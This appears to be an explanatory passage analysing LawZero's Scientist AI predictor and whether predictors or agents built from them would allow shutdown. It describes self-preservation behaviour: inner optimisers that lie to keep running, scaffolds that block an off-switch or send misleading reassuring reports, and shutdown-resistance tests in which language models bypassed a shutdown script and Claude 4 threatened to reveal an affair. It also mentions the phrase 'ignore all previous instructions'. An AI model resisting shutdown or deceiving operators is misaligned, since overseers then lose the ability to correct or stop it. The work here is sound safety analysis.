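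A learner can act on an incentive that its designers have removed. Krueger and colleagues built a game in which defecting always raised the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowered the next reward by 1. They set a Q-learning agent to ignore future rewards, so it should have defected. In three of five runs it went on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The agent tended to repeat its actions, so when it cooperated it had usually cooperated on the previous step, and it credited the current cooperation with the reward produced by the earlier one. Scoring each forecast separately might fail in the same way if a predictor's past answers affect the questions it gets now.

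To fix this, they moved the learners between copies of the task, so that one learner's manipulation benefited a different learner. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also made users' interests change faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a weak system passing such a test is little evidence about a stronger one.

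The researchers deliberately built the loopholes into these toy tasks, so the results show how selection can find an incentive but don't measure how often this happens in practice. LawZero's ban on choosing checkpoints by their deployment record would rule out the kind of selection that caused most of the problems in these tasks.

### An optimiser inside the network

Training searches for a network that predicts well, and that network might be what researchers call an inner optimiser, meaning that it works by searching for outputs that achieve something. If its goal were to keep running, it would do best to predict accurately throughout training, because errors lead to changes in the network, and to give false answers only when they would help it keep running. Nobody could distinguish it from an honest predictor using the training data.

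LawZero's training objective has a single minimum, at the Bayesian posterior. A network that reached it exactly would give no false answers, but real training stops short of it. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous inner optimiser would then either show up in the predictor's explanations or cause a pattern of errors on safety questions, and that training penalises such a pattern. They concede that a network may have beliefs that it can't express in words, and these wouldn't appear in any explanation. The penalty also depends on including enough safety questions in training, so they require developers to give such questions a minimum share of the weight.

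In 2025 Bengio and colleagues offered another reason for optimism. A network has limited computing power, so working out a complex plan to take control would leave less of it for making predictions. This argument is much weaker against a simple rule, such as underestimating the benefits of being replaced, which takes almost no computation.

None of the experiments above demonstrates an inner optimiser. Krueger and colleagues' predictors were too simple to contain one, and Tice and colleagues' models could have made their choices by imitating characters.

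### Theories that contain a schemer

A goal could also influence predictions without any flaw in the network. A Bayesian predictor averages over many theories of the world, and in 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of these could contain agents with an interest in the predictions. For example, a theory's simple laws might give rise to intelligent beings who work out that somebody is using part of their world to make forecasts. They could supply correct forecasts for years, then a false one when it would gain them influence. Until then, the theory could fit the data as well as one that keeps predicting correctly.

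Bengio and colleagues replied in 2025 that a hidden agenda makes a theory longer. A theory that takes $L$ bits to describe has a prior probability proportional to $2^{-L}$, so ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" make it $2^{10}=1024$ times less likely a priori. An elaborate agenda would need many more than ten bits.

The reply works well if it is right about the length. For example, if the honest theory gives a 90% chance of some harm and a scheming version ten bits longer gives 0%, the weighted average is still 89.9%, so the lie barely changes the answer.

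However, the reply rests on the assumption that the scheming theory is an honest theory with something added. In Christiano's story it is a different theory, and the agents arise from its laws without any extra instructions. Nobody has worked out which theory would be shorter, but if the scheming one were shorter by ten bits, the same arithmetic would favour it by 1024 to 1.

The length of a theory also depends on the language that describes it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) makes this objection to the best-known simplicity prior, which measures theories by the length of computer programs. Different choices of idealised computer give different priors and predictions. Ten bits is a small margin, because a language with a short expression for "agent" could save that much.

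Data can outweigh ten bits in either direction. If one theory gives each item of data 1% more probability than another does, it gains a factor of 1024, or ten bits, after about 700 items. Bengio and colleagues expect this to count against schemers, since adding an agenda to a theory is likely to spoil some of its predictions. But if a theory's agents wait before they lie, the data won't count against it until they do. The 2025 paper calls for more research on this threat.

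In 2026 Bengio and colleagues added that a posterior can include models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent. If an explanation involving such an agent came to dominate the posterior, people could discover it by asking the predictor to explain the data. The guardrail would also become more cautious, because the posterior would assign a higher probability to the agent doing harm.

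This is a good answer if the theory correctly predicts the harm that its schemer will do. In Christiano's case the theory's forecast is the lie, so its estimate of the risk would be low. LawZero's definition of a dangerous predictor wouldn't help either, because it measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm. Bengio and colleagues treat whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers as a separate question that their theorems don't settle.

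### When a small goal is enough

Suppose one of these routes leaves a predictor with a weight $w$ on some outcome, such as people continuing to use it. If it acts on that weight, it resists shutdown when

$$wV>c,$$

where $V$ is how much of the outcome shutdown would destroy and $c$ is the cost of resisting. For a goal-free predictor $w$ is zero. If resisting is also free, the two sides are exactly equal and, as in Thornley's theorem, the slightest positive weight is enough to tip the balance.

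For a predictor that training has made accurate, the cost of resisting is mostly a loss of accuracy. Take the earlier case in which operators switch the predictor off if it puts its own chance of a serious fault above 0.5. If the true chance is $p$, answering 0.5 instead adds $(p-0.5)^2$ to its quadratic loss. That is 0.16 if the true chance is 0.9, but only 0.0001 if it is 0.51. The predictor therefore gives a false answer whenever

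$$0<p-0.5<\sqrt{wV}.$$

If $wV$ is 0.001, this happens for true chances between 0.5 and about 0.53. The width of this range is proportional to the square root of the weight, so making the weight a hundred times smaller makes the range only ten times narrower.

The sharp cutoff is part of the problem. Suppose instead that the chance of shutdown rises linearly with the answer. Lowering the answer by $d$ then gains $wVd$ and loses $d^2$, so the best $d$ is $wV/2$, or 0.0005 in this example. Nobody would notice or mind an error that small. Operators can't always avoid cutoffs, since a system is either on or off, but they could base the decision on several kinds of evidence.

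These calculations assume that the network weighs its goal against accuracy as an agent would. They also cover only one false answer, which would rarely protect a system for long. Operators can ask again in different words, look for the fault themselves or consult another predictor. To keep fooling them, the system might need 100 mutually consistent false answers. If each is 0.4 away from the truth, the total penalty for inaccuracy is 16, and a $wV$ of 0.001 is far too small to outweigh it.

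*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) makes a related argument from the game of Go. If about one move in a hundred is good, a random player's chance of making 100 good moves in a row is $0.01^{100}=10^{-200}$. Singling out a winning strategy then takes about 664 bits of information, which Bengio proposes as a measure of agency. Predictors that could reliably steer people into giving them more power would be just as rare among all possible predictors, so training would be very unlikely to produce one by chance.

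The 2026 paper applies the same reasoning to a predictor that acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the guardrail to approve 100 harmful messages to each of them, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, a fraction $0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$ would make them all. Bengio and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and say their theorem doesn't assume independence.

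That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that the errors are independent, though. A thermometer that reads five degrees low gives ten thousand wrong readings because of one fault. If one predictor in a thousand strongly underestimated the harm that conversations can do, about one in a thousand might approve all 10,000 messages. A slight bias wouldn't produce so many false answers, but a strong general one could, and it needn't involve a goal.

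Some serious harms also require very few false answers. Operators might cancel a shutdown because of one wrong forecast and not get another chance to shut the system down. LawZero's argument covers only harms that require many errors or very large ones.

### LawZero's bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues' main theorem uses the idea that dangerous predictors are rare. The theorem concerns a harm that the designers specify, such as the system reducing people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. A guardrail first blocks any answer that, by the predictor's own estimate, would raise the risk of that harm too much. A predictor is dangerous if releasing its remaining answers still raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit, compared with releasing no answers.

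The theorem sorts predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, so that it compares each predictor with others that are about equally good. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\le C\,R.$$

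After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most $C$ times what it was before, so it is at most $CR$. The overall chance is an average of these shares, so it is also at most $CR$.

Suppose $R$ is one in a billion. If training increases the share by a factor of at most a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If the factor is a hundred million, the bound is only one in ten, and at a billion it rules out nothing. The theorem's usefulness depends on $R$ and this factor, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

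| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most $CR$ | Proved, if $C$ is finite |
| $R$ is very small | Argued, not measured |
| $C$ is not very large | Argued, not measured |
| The ideal posterior is safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |

The last row matters because if the posterior itself were dangerous, predictors very close to it would probably be dangerous too, and $R$ could be close to 1. If the posterior is safe, a simpler result that doesn't need $C$ or $R$ shows that a predictor close enough to it is also safe. The bound is meant for predictors that are not yet that close.

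The case for a small $R$ is geometric. In an example with a million questions, a predictor's errors form a list of a million numbers, and 100 of the questions matter for the harm. If the list points in a random direction, those 100 questions account for 0.01% of the total squared error on average. If the predictor is dangerous only when they account for at least 1%, the chance that it is dangerous is below one in $10^{7{,}860}$, according to the formula that Bengio and colleagues give for this case.

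But a network's errors don't point in random directions. There are few records of AI systems escaping human control, for example, so a predictor might do worst on those 100 questions. If they typically accounted for 1% of its squared error, the formula would offer no protection, although the errors would still have to point in the dangerous direction. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity can disappear if the harmful errors barely affect the loss.

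Turner's objection to counting arguments also applies here. In the addition example, building and training the network made correct addition enormously more likely than a random choice among the functions that fit the data would have, although no training signal concerned the unseen sums. Some of that increase may have come from the network's design and starting weights, which would count towards $R$, and some from training, which would count towards $C$. Either way, we can't show that $CR$ is small by counting patterns of error. Counting is no more reliable as an argument for safety here than it was as an argument for danger in the power-seeking theorems.

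The case for a modest $C$ is that LawZero's training contains no signal that favours predictors for the consequences of their answers. The dangerous share could therefore grow only if danger were accidentally connected to something that training does respond to. Evidence from language models suggests that such accidents can be hard to foresee. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary fine-tuning data but cause an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. In a test with 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted the effect correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model.

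Ye and colleagues searched for these datasets with methods such as simulated evolution, so we can't infer from their number how often ordinary data has such effects. But they also mention that a dataset of business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which nobody had planned. These language models had already learned to imitate people, and the new data may have brought out a character they could imitate. If LawZero trained a predictor from random weights on communication acts, the predictor might have no such character to bring out, but nobody has trained one to check.

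Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. They also suggest checking whether anything training responds to, such as gradient size, differs between the dangerous predictors in a band and the others, which would be a sign that $C$ is large. Measuring $R$ for accurate predictors is harder, because a network with random weights is almost never accurate. Researchers would need a way to find accurate networks that doesn't favour or avoid the dangerous ones.

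## How the shutdown problem returns in agents built from predictors

Suppose LawZero's training works and produces an accurate predictor that has no goals. A developer then writes a scaffold that uses the predictor to estimate how likely various plans are to succeed, and carries out the plan with the highest estimate. The resulting system can resist shutdown even though the predictor still has no goals.

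### Choosing the plan most likely to succeed

Suppose a hospital uses such a system to copy patient records to a new server overnight. There is a 20% chance that staff will switch the system off midway, for instance because they need the old server. If they don't, copying the records works 90% of the time, so the plan of just copying them has a success probability of $0.8\times0.9=0.72$. Another plan is to block the off-switch first. That takes up part of the night, so the copying then works only 88% of the time, but nobody can interrupt it. The scaffold queries the predictor about both plans, gets 0.72 and 0.88, and blocks the off-switch.

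A more honest predictor wouldn't help, because both answers are true. The question introduces the preference for a finished transfer, and a line of code acts on that preference by sorting the plans and running the top one. Of the three components of agency that Fornasiere and colleagues describe, the predictor supplies the intelligence, and the scaffold adds the goal and the means to act on it.

If the risk of interruption is $s$ instead of 20%, the plain plan succeeds with probability $0.9(1-s)$, so the scaffold blocks the switch whenever $s$ is above about 2.2%. If blocking took no time, the scaffold would block the switch at any chance of a shutdown, as in Thornley's theorem.

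The developer could instead ask how likely each plan is to succeed if nobody switches the system off. The plain plan then scores 0.90 and the blocking plan 0.88, so the scaffold leaves the switch alone. But the predictor may treat the lack of a shutdown as evidence about how the night went. Suppose another plan is to call staff to the switch whenever the copying goes wrong. Under that plan, the copying has almost always gone well on nights when nobody presses the switch, so the plan scores close to 1. When a utility-indifferent agent builds an arm to press its own button, it does so for the same reason.

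The scaffold can avoid the bet by asking about an intervention in which the switch stays unpressed whatever happens. But it then has no reason to keep the switch working, and it will shut down the machine that runs the switch if doing so would raise the chance of a successful transfer from 0.90 to 0.91. Research on utility indifference therefore applies to the wording of the scaffold's question, even though goal-free predictors were supposed to make that research unnecessary.

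### Other ways to get an agent

Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that asking the Scientist AI for action plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, even without a reward function. One concern was that sampling plans with a high probability might mimic reward maximisation.

How closely it does so depends on how hard the goal is. Suppose the scaffold doesn't look for the best plan, but draws one at random from the plans that technicians would use, given that the transfer succeeds. If 1% of technicians would block the switch, the chance of drawing a blocking plan is

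$$\frac{0.01\times0.88}{0.01\times0.88+0.99\times0.72}\approx1.2\%,$$

which is hardly more than before. Now suppose the scaffold asks for a policy that succeeds on 30 nights in a row. Each night multiplies the odds of blocking by $0.88/0.72\approx1.22$, and 30 nights multiply them by about 410, so the chance of drawing a blocking policy is 81%. Sampling is much safer than maximising when the goal is easy, but that advantage disappears as the goal gets harder.

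A scaffold could also query the predictor for what a capable agent would do next, and then take that action. A conscientious technician would leave the system's off-switch alone, but an agent selected purely for its success rate might well block it, and an honest predictor would output that prediction. The developer's choice of agent therefore determines how the system treats its off-switch.

LawZero's predictor keeps no memory between queries, but a scaffold can supply one by including earlier answers and new observations in each query. Suppose the hospital has never interrupted a transfer, so the predictor estimates the risk at 1% and the scaffold follows the plain plan. Then staff interrupt two transfers. With those interruptions included in the next query, the predictor estimates the risk at 20%, and the scaffold starts blocking the switch. To the staff, the system would seem to have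 learned to protect itself, although nobody had changed the network.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested two safeguards, which are to leave the AI out of the query or to stipulate that it has no effect on the world. Either is fine for a forecast, but neither works for a system that carries out its own plans, because the system's chance of success depends on whether it keeps running.

Finally, people could use the predictor to help design a more capable AI. The 2025 paper proposes first asking it whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible at all, and if so, how to build one. The paper argues that people could trust an honest predictor with this work, whereas an untrusted agent might propose code with hidden back doors. This is a real advantage, but if the designers ask which design will complete the most tasks, designs that are hard to interrupt will score well for the same reason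 that the blocking plan did. The designers won't learn that these designs are hard to interrupt unless they also ask about that.

Readers of podcast host Rob Wiblin's interview with Bengio, recorded in April 2026, disagreed about whether people would ask a predictor about risks. One hoped they would ask whether a given alignment strategy would lead to disaster and take an answer like "88.5% probability" seriously. Another expected many users to skip that question and just ask how to build superintelligence.

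### Yudkowsky's reply to the tool proposal

The hospital's scaffold differs from Karnofsky's tool AI only in that it carries out the best plan instead of reporting it. Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky in 2012 that reporting is less safe than it sounds, and that designing such a tool would take much the same expertise as designing a safe agent. For example, the designers of either would have to get the AI to identify the user within its model of the world.

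He argued in part that no program can check every possible action, so a tool that plans better than people needs a powerful search. He gave the example of Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that can solve any position in 20. A tool that improved on such results would have to do original research and write its own code. Its reports would depend on which ideas its search could easily produce, as well as on the user's goal.

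Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the reports. If a tool says that a DNA sequence makes a protein that cures cancer, the user may have to trust it. Developers could require plans that users understand, but the tool would then be choosing explanations for their effect on the user. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that the patient will soon die of it, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

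LawZero's training rules are meant to prevent this in the predictor, since they never reward an answer for its effect on the reader. A scaffold that chose explanations by their predicted effect on the reader would bring the problem back.

In the hospital case, reporting the plan would help a lot, because a person who reads "first, block the off-switch" can say no. But they might miss a change of permissions in one step of a thousand-step plan. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress in working out exactly what we gain when a person approves an AI's suggestion.

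People also have reasons to let AI systems act without human approval. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software already works this way. Trading programs place orders within microseconds, and cars adjust their fuel mix without any input from the driver. A reader of Wiblin's interview made the same point about war, arguing that an army that uses AI only to advise on where to aim is at a disadvantage against one whose AI also fires the weapons.

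### What a guardrail has to count as harm

LawZero's main remedy is the guardrail. Whether it would protect the hospital's off-switch depends on what the designers count as harm. Suppose they count the loss of patient records, and an interruption midway corrupts the records half of the time. The plain plan then has a 10% chance of causing harm, while the blocking plan might have a 1% chance. A guardrail with a 5% limit would reject the plain plan and approve the one that blocks the switch.

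So the designers have to define harm to include losing the ability to stop the system, as a harm in itself. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give one such definition, which covers a system that copies its weights to an external server or persuades its operators to disable monitoring. With a definition like that, the guardrail would reject the blocking plan.

But the system could also send staff a reassuring progress report. If this reduced the chance of a shutdown from 20% to 5%, the transfer would succeed with probability $0.95\times0.9=0.855$, and the switch would work all night. A true report that staff wanted anyway doesn't seem like interference, but a true report that left out the one fact that would have worried them does. Somebody has to define interference in words that the predictor can apply to cases nobody has thought of.

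Bengio and colleagues say that choosing the harmful event is a very difficult question, and they do not try to settle it. They write that a definition of that event that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They add that the definition doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. That is reasonable for a predictor that only answers questions, but an agent searches for plans that both succeed and get past the guardrail, and that search is a form of optimisation pressure. Bengio and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that pursuing a goal that conflicts with the safety rules could lead to unsafe loopholes.

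A search also makes honest mistakes more dangerous. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one in a thousand of the plans that would disable the switch. It will probably reject them all if the scaffold considers only ten such plans, but about 100 will get through if the scaffold considers 100,000. Those plans will tend to have the highest chances of success because nobody can interrupt them. The 2025 paper describes a similar effect, in which optimising against an overconfident model finds "false treasures" that exist only in the model. LawZero's safety theorem doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes like these.

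The 2025 design tries to make the guardrail cautious by having it block any action that would be harmful under some plausible reading of the rules. If the progress report has a 5% chance of counting as manipulation, and the designers treat 5% as plausible, the guardrail blocks it. It would also block many reports that the staff would have liked to read.

Harm can build up in small steps too. The 2026 guardrail measures each action by how much it raises the log-odds of harm, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose the chance of losing control of the system is 1% and the limit for each action is 0.1. An action that raises the log-odds by 0.05 passes. If the effects of a hundred such actions add up, the log-odds rise by 5 and the chance of losing control rises from 1% to 60%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that acceptable steps can combine in this way. They suggest, among other things, dividing a fixed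 total among the steps, but they leave the details to future work.

When the guardrail makes a predictor withhold an answer, usually nothing happens, and the 2026 analysis assumes that this is the cautious choice. But an agent that stops halfway through a transfer may leave the records inconsistent. The paper says that agents need a conservative default action instead. For the hospital, this might mean returning to the old server, which somebody would have to plan and test beforehand.

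### How much a Bayesian guardrail can promise

Suppose the designers have defined harm well. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, asks whether a Bayesian predictor can then put a limit on the chance that an action does harm. The difficulty is that the predictor doesn't know which theory of the world is true. The paper proves that the true theory $\tau^*$ is unlikely ever to lose most of its support:

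$$\Pr\big(P(\tau^*\mid Z_{1:t})<\delta\,P(\tau^*)\text{ for some }t\big)\le\delta.$$

Here $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior probability of the true theory, $Z_{1:t}$ is the data up to time $t$, and $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.

If the true theory starts with a prior of 10% and $\delta$ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.5%, however long the system runs. A guardrail can therefore use the highest estimate of harm among all theories with a posterior of at least 0.5%. With 95% confidence, this estimate will never be lower than the true chance of harm.

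For example, suppose that under one theory, with a posterior of 1%, a plan has an 80% chance of disabling the off-switch, and under all the other theories it has none. The average estimate is 0.8%, so a guardrail that uses the average and a limit of 5% approves the plan. The cautious guardrail uses the 80% estimate and blocks it. The bound applies to each action no matter who proposed it, so this works against any agent, including one trying to get round the guardrail.

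The drawback is that any theory with a little support can block a plan. Nobody knows the prior of the true theory, either. Under a prior that favours short theories, a true theory that takes 100 bits to describe has a prior of about $10^{-30}$. To be sure of including it, the guardrail would have to take into account theories with practically no support, and it might never approve anything. The result also requires the true theory to be among those the predictor considers, and a real network would only approximate the posterior.

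### Limits of filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) reaches the more pessimistic general conclusion that developers can't make a system safe just by adding filters from outside. It proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It also describes settings where no efficient filter can recognise harmful outputs, even if the filter has more computing power than the model.

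Ball and colleagues apply this to the Scientist AI. If it is less capable than the agent it supervises, it can't reliably block harmful prompts. They also ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all if the Scientist AI is equally capable.

Bengio and colleagues already gave part of a reply in their 2025 paper. They say that companies may deploy agents whether or not it is wise, and that a guardrail that catches most harmful actions is better than none. They also come close to agreeing with Ball and colleagues when they say that strong guarantees would probably require constraints on how developers build the agent, and suggest starting with a Scientist AI and turning it into an agent.

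The theorems are also weaker evidence about ordinary systems than the conclusion suggests. They show that some models cannot be made safe by any filter, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. A filter might work well on most of the models people actually build. But developers who can't see what their model has learned don't know whether it is one of the exceptions.

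In the interview with Wiblin, Bengio describes a design in which the same model would serve as both agent and guardrail, answering different kinds of questions in each role. There would then be no separately trained agent trying to get past the guardrail. The drawback is that the agent and the guardrail would share their mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that shutting down a machine won't affect the off-switch, the agent will choose that plan and the guardrail will approve it, even though neither is trying to deceive anyone.

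*AI Safety* therefore treats the predictor as one part of a larger system. In its example, an agentic scaffold proposes to install a software patch and the predictor estimates the consequences. Independent verification and operational controls provide further checks. In the hospital, the simplest operational control would be putting the off-switch on a machine that the scaffold can't access.

### Language models and a shutdown script

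Researchers have tested whether current AI systems get round a shutdown that would interrupt their work. Thorstad describes the most thorough of these tests. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, the models learned that running the command again would start a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

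The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with the task, and to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

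According to Thorstad, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, removed the effect completely in three leading models in a follow-up study. They only had to add to the strengthened instructions that complying meant continuing to run the command. Resistance also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. If the models had been trying to survive, this reason should have made them resist more. It seems more likely that they were trying to finish the maths problems and were unsure what their instructions allowed.

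Thorstad adds that this was a single study of one task that involved no serious harm, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. He accepts that the results show some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but not that future systems would do so when a catastrophe was at stake. He also mentions an Anthropic test in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A misunderstanding about how to follow instructions is a less convincing explanation for this behavior.

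We can learn little about pure predictors from these experiments, because developers had also trained the models with human feedback and with rewards for completing tasks, and the tests can't separate the effects of each stage. Running the same test on copies of a model from before and after each stage would give better evidence of that stage's effect.

The maths test still resembles the hospital example. A scaffold that queried a predictor for the plan most likely to solve every problem would also bypass the script, even without a drive to survive, because a system that has shut down can't solve any problems. A clearer instruction was enough for most of the language models, but it would make no difference to such a scaffold unless somebody also changed the query.

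### LawZero's plans for agents

LawZero originally presented the Scientist AI as an alternative to agents, but now hopes to build agents from it. Bengio told Wiblin that this was the next step in the research programme after the guardrail. The agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

Putting both goals into one question isn't enough to protect the off-switch. Suppose the hospital's safety goal is that staff can stop the system at any time. The plain plan has a 0.72 probability of success and, if it succeeds, a 99% chance of meeting the safety goal, for a combined probability of 0.71. Another plan has a 0.88 probability of success but only an 85% chance of meeting the safety goal if it succeeds, for a combined probability of 0.75. An agent that picks the plan with the highest combined probability would choose the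 second, even though it has a 15% chance of leaving staff unable to stop the system at some point if it succeeds. The safety goal needs a separate limit that a higher chance of success can't outweigh. A guardrail could provide this, but it would still have the usual problems of definition and error.

Bengio said that the same kind of mathematics could give the agent guarantees like the predictor's. In its transcript of the podcast, 80,000 Hours adds that LawZero would train the agent in a way that provides them. The existing proof seems unlikely to carry over unchanged, because the argument that its bound is small relies on training that never rewards a predictor for the actual or predicted consequences of its answers. If LawZero trains an agent to choose actions that are likely to achieve a goal, the training will favour actions for their predicted consequences. In the hospital, blocking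 the off-switch makes success more likely, so training would reward a dangerous action systematically rather than by accident.

LawZero released the safety case for its predictor in July 2026 and said then that extending the work to agents was a subject of current research. The paper lists safety cases for such agents as future work and leaves open whether the predictor's safety properties would hold when several predictors interact. LawZero's guarantees therefore do not yet cover whether an agent built from its predictor would allow its operators to shut it down.

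Even a complete proof would apply only while people kept the safeguards in place. Bengio acknowledged in the interview that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the agent to fend for itself.

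## Correcting the beliefs of a Bayesian predictor

Suppose the hospital stops using agents and keeps only the predictor. A technician asks how likely it is that the wire to a generator's off-switch has come loose, and the predictor answers 0.001. The technician has looked at the wire and thinks it is loose. The predictor only answers questions, so it can't stop anyone from repairing the wire or switching off the predictor itself. But it may keep answering 0.001 after the technician has told it this is wrong, and a guardrail that relies on the answer could then approve plans it should block.

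A system can let operators alter it or turn it off and still not change its estimates when they disagree with it. Whether it changes its estimates depends on how it treats what people say.

### Communication acts and the flat Earth

LawZero's predictor would learn from a dataset with only two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. Anything else is a communication act, which records that a named source said something at a certain time and place. Bengio and colleagues cite the Flat Earth Society, whose website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s². The dataset would record that the society made this claim, without recording whether it is true.

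The truth of the claim becomes a latent variable, which the predictor has to infer because it can't observe it. Whenever a record contains a claim, training has to include the claim's truth among the possible explanations for why somebody made it. The society may have said that the Earth accelerates upwards because this is true, or because its members reject the usual account of gravity. If the whole Earth accelerated like that, gravity would be equally strong everywhere, but measurements show that it isn't. The predictor should therefore give the claim a very low probability, while still learning something about the society.

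Fornasiere and colleagues imagine somebody flooding the internet with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on this text would claim that the Earth is flat, and every extra copy would make the problem worse. They argue that a predictor trained on attributed text avoids this problem, because it only learns more from each copy about the people who make the claim.

Attribution isn't quite enough for this, though. Suppose the predictor takes each source to be right 51% of the time and treats a thousand copies as independent. Each copy multiplies the odds that the Earth is flat by $0.51/0.49\approx1.04$, and a thousand copies multiply them by more than $10^{17}$, which would overwhelm almost any evidence to the contrary. To avoid this, the predictor also has to work out that the copies have a common origin.

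The same treatment should make the predictor hard to manipulate. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that familiar ways of tricking language models will probably stop working, because the predictor treats "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that someone wrote those words. Beginning a question with "I believe" shouldn't make it give a flattering answer either.

An operator's message saying "you are wrong" is only a record that someone wrote those words. If a predictor changed its beliefs after every such message, operators could correct it easily, but anyone who could impersonate an operator could also change its beliefs.

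### What an operator's word is worth

By Bayes' rule, a statement changes the odds of a claim according to how much likelier people are to make the statement if the claim is true:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{statement}\mid\text{claim true})}{\Pr(\text{statement}\mid\text{claim false})}.$$

If the technician is right about wires 95% of the time, the fraction is $0.95/0.05=19$. The odds that the wire is loose start at 1 to 999 and rise to 19 to 999, which is a probability of about 2%.

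The predictor's estimate can reasonably stay low after a warning from a technician who is nearly always right, because most warnings are false when loose wires are rare. Among a thousand wires for which 0.001 is the correct estimate, about one is loose, and the technician will probably notice it. The technician will also mistake about 50 of the sound wires for loose ones, so only one of roughly 51 warnings is correct.

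If operators make their mistakes independently, each additional operator multiplies the odds by another factor of 19. More operators help much less if they tend to be wrong together, for example if half of each operator's mistakes come from a shared manual that misleads all of them whenever it misleads one.

| Operators who report a loose wire | Independent mistakes | Half of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
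| 1 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 27% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 87% | 3.5% |

A third operator adds nothing when all three use the shared manual. If two operators agree on something false, the error almost certainly came from the manual, and another reader of the same manual can't rule that out.

An operator's statement is much stronger evidence when the operator is in a special position to know whether it is true. A technician who has just cut the wire might be wrong about it once in 10,000 times, and the technician's statement alone would raise the probability to about 91%.

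Operators can also make their reports weaker evidence by testing the predictor with false ones. Suppose they falsely report a loose wire in a further 10% of the cases where the wire is sound. The likelihood ratio for a report falls from 19 to $0.95/0.15\approx6.3$, and one report then raises the probability of a loose wire to only 0.6%.

### Four ways to correct an estimate

Telling the predictor that it is wrong can fail to correct its beliefs, even if it reasons perfectly. Operators have three other options, none of which requires the predictor to trust what anyone tells it.

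People can correct a Bayesian predictor's beliefs by giving it more observations. Suppose a technician tests a wire with a meter that always detects a loose wire and gives a false alarm for one secure wire in a thousand. A positive reading raises the predictor's probability that the wire is loose from 0.1% to 50%. If the technician also says the wire is loose, the probability rises to 95%, so testimony that has little effect on its own can be decisive when combined with physical evidence. The reading can't be added to the training dataset until the next training run, so until then the technician has to include it in every query about the wire.

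A factual record should describe an observation, such as what a meter displayed. If somebody instead enters "the wire is loose" as a factual observation, the ideal posterior gives it a probability of 1, because Bayes' rule treats every record in the data as true. No later measurement can lower that probability, so if the entry was a mistake, the developers have to delete it and retrain. Bengio and colleagues accept that the sorting of records will contain rare errors, and recommend data-quality checks and more cautious answers in safety-critical uses. Access to the factual records also needs protection, since anyone who can write them can make the predictor certain of a falsehood.

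Developers can change the prior, or the old data, and retrain. Moving an estimate from 0.001 to 0.5 means multiplying the odds by 999. If the prior favours short theories, this is equivalent to treating theories in which the wire is loose as about ten bits shorter. The change will also affect other answers, and developers may not notice which ones. It also weakens the case for safety, because Bengio and colleagues assume that developers choose the prior and the data on purely epistemic grounds. Developers who keep adjusting them until they like the answers violate that assumption.

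Finally, operators can override the output. They can add a line to the scaffold that treats the wire as loose until somebody has inspected it, whatever the predictor's estimate. This takes little time or effort, and it works even if nobody understands why the predictor is wrong. But it changes only the answers it covers. If someone asks whether the generator will stop when staff press the switch, the predictor still answers as if the wire were sound.

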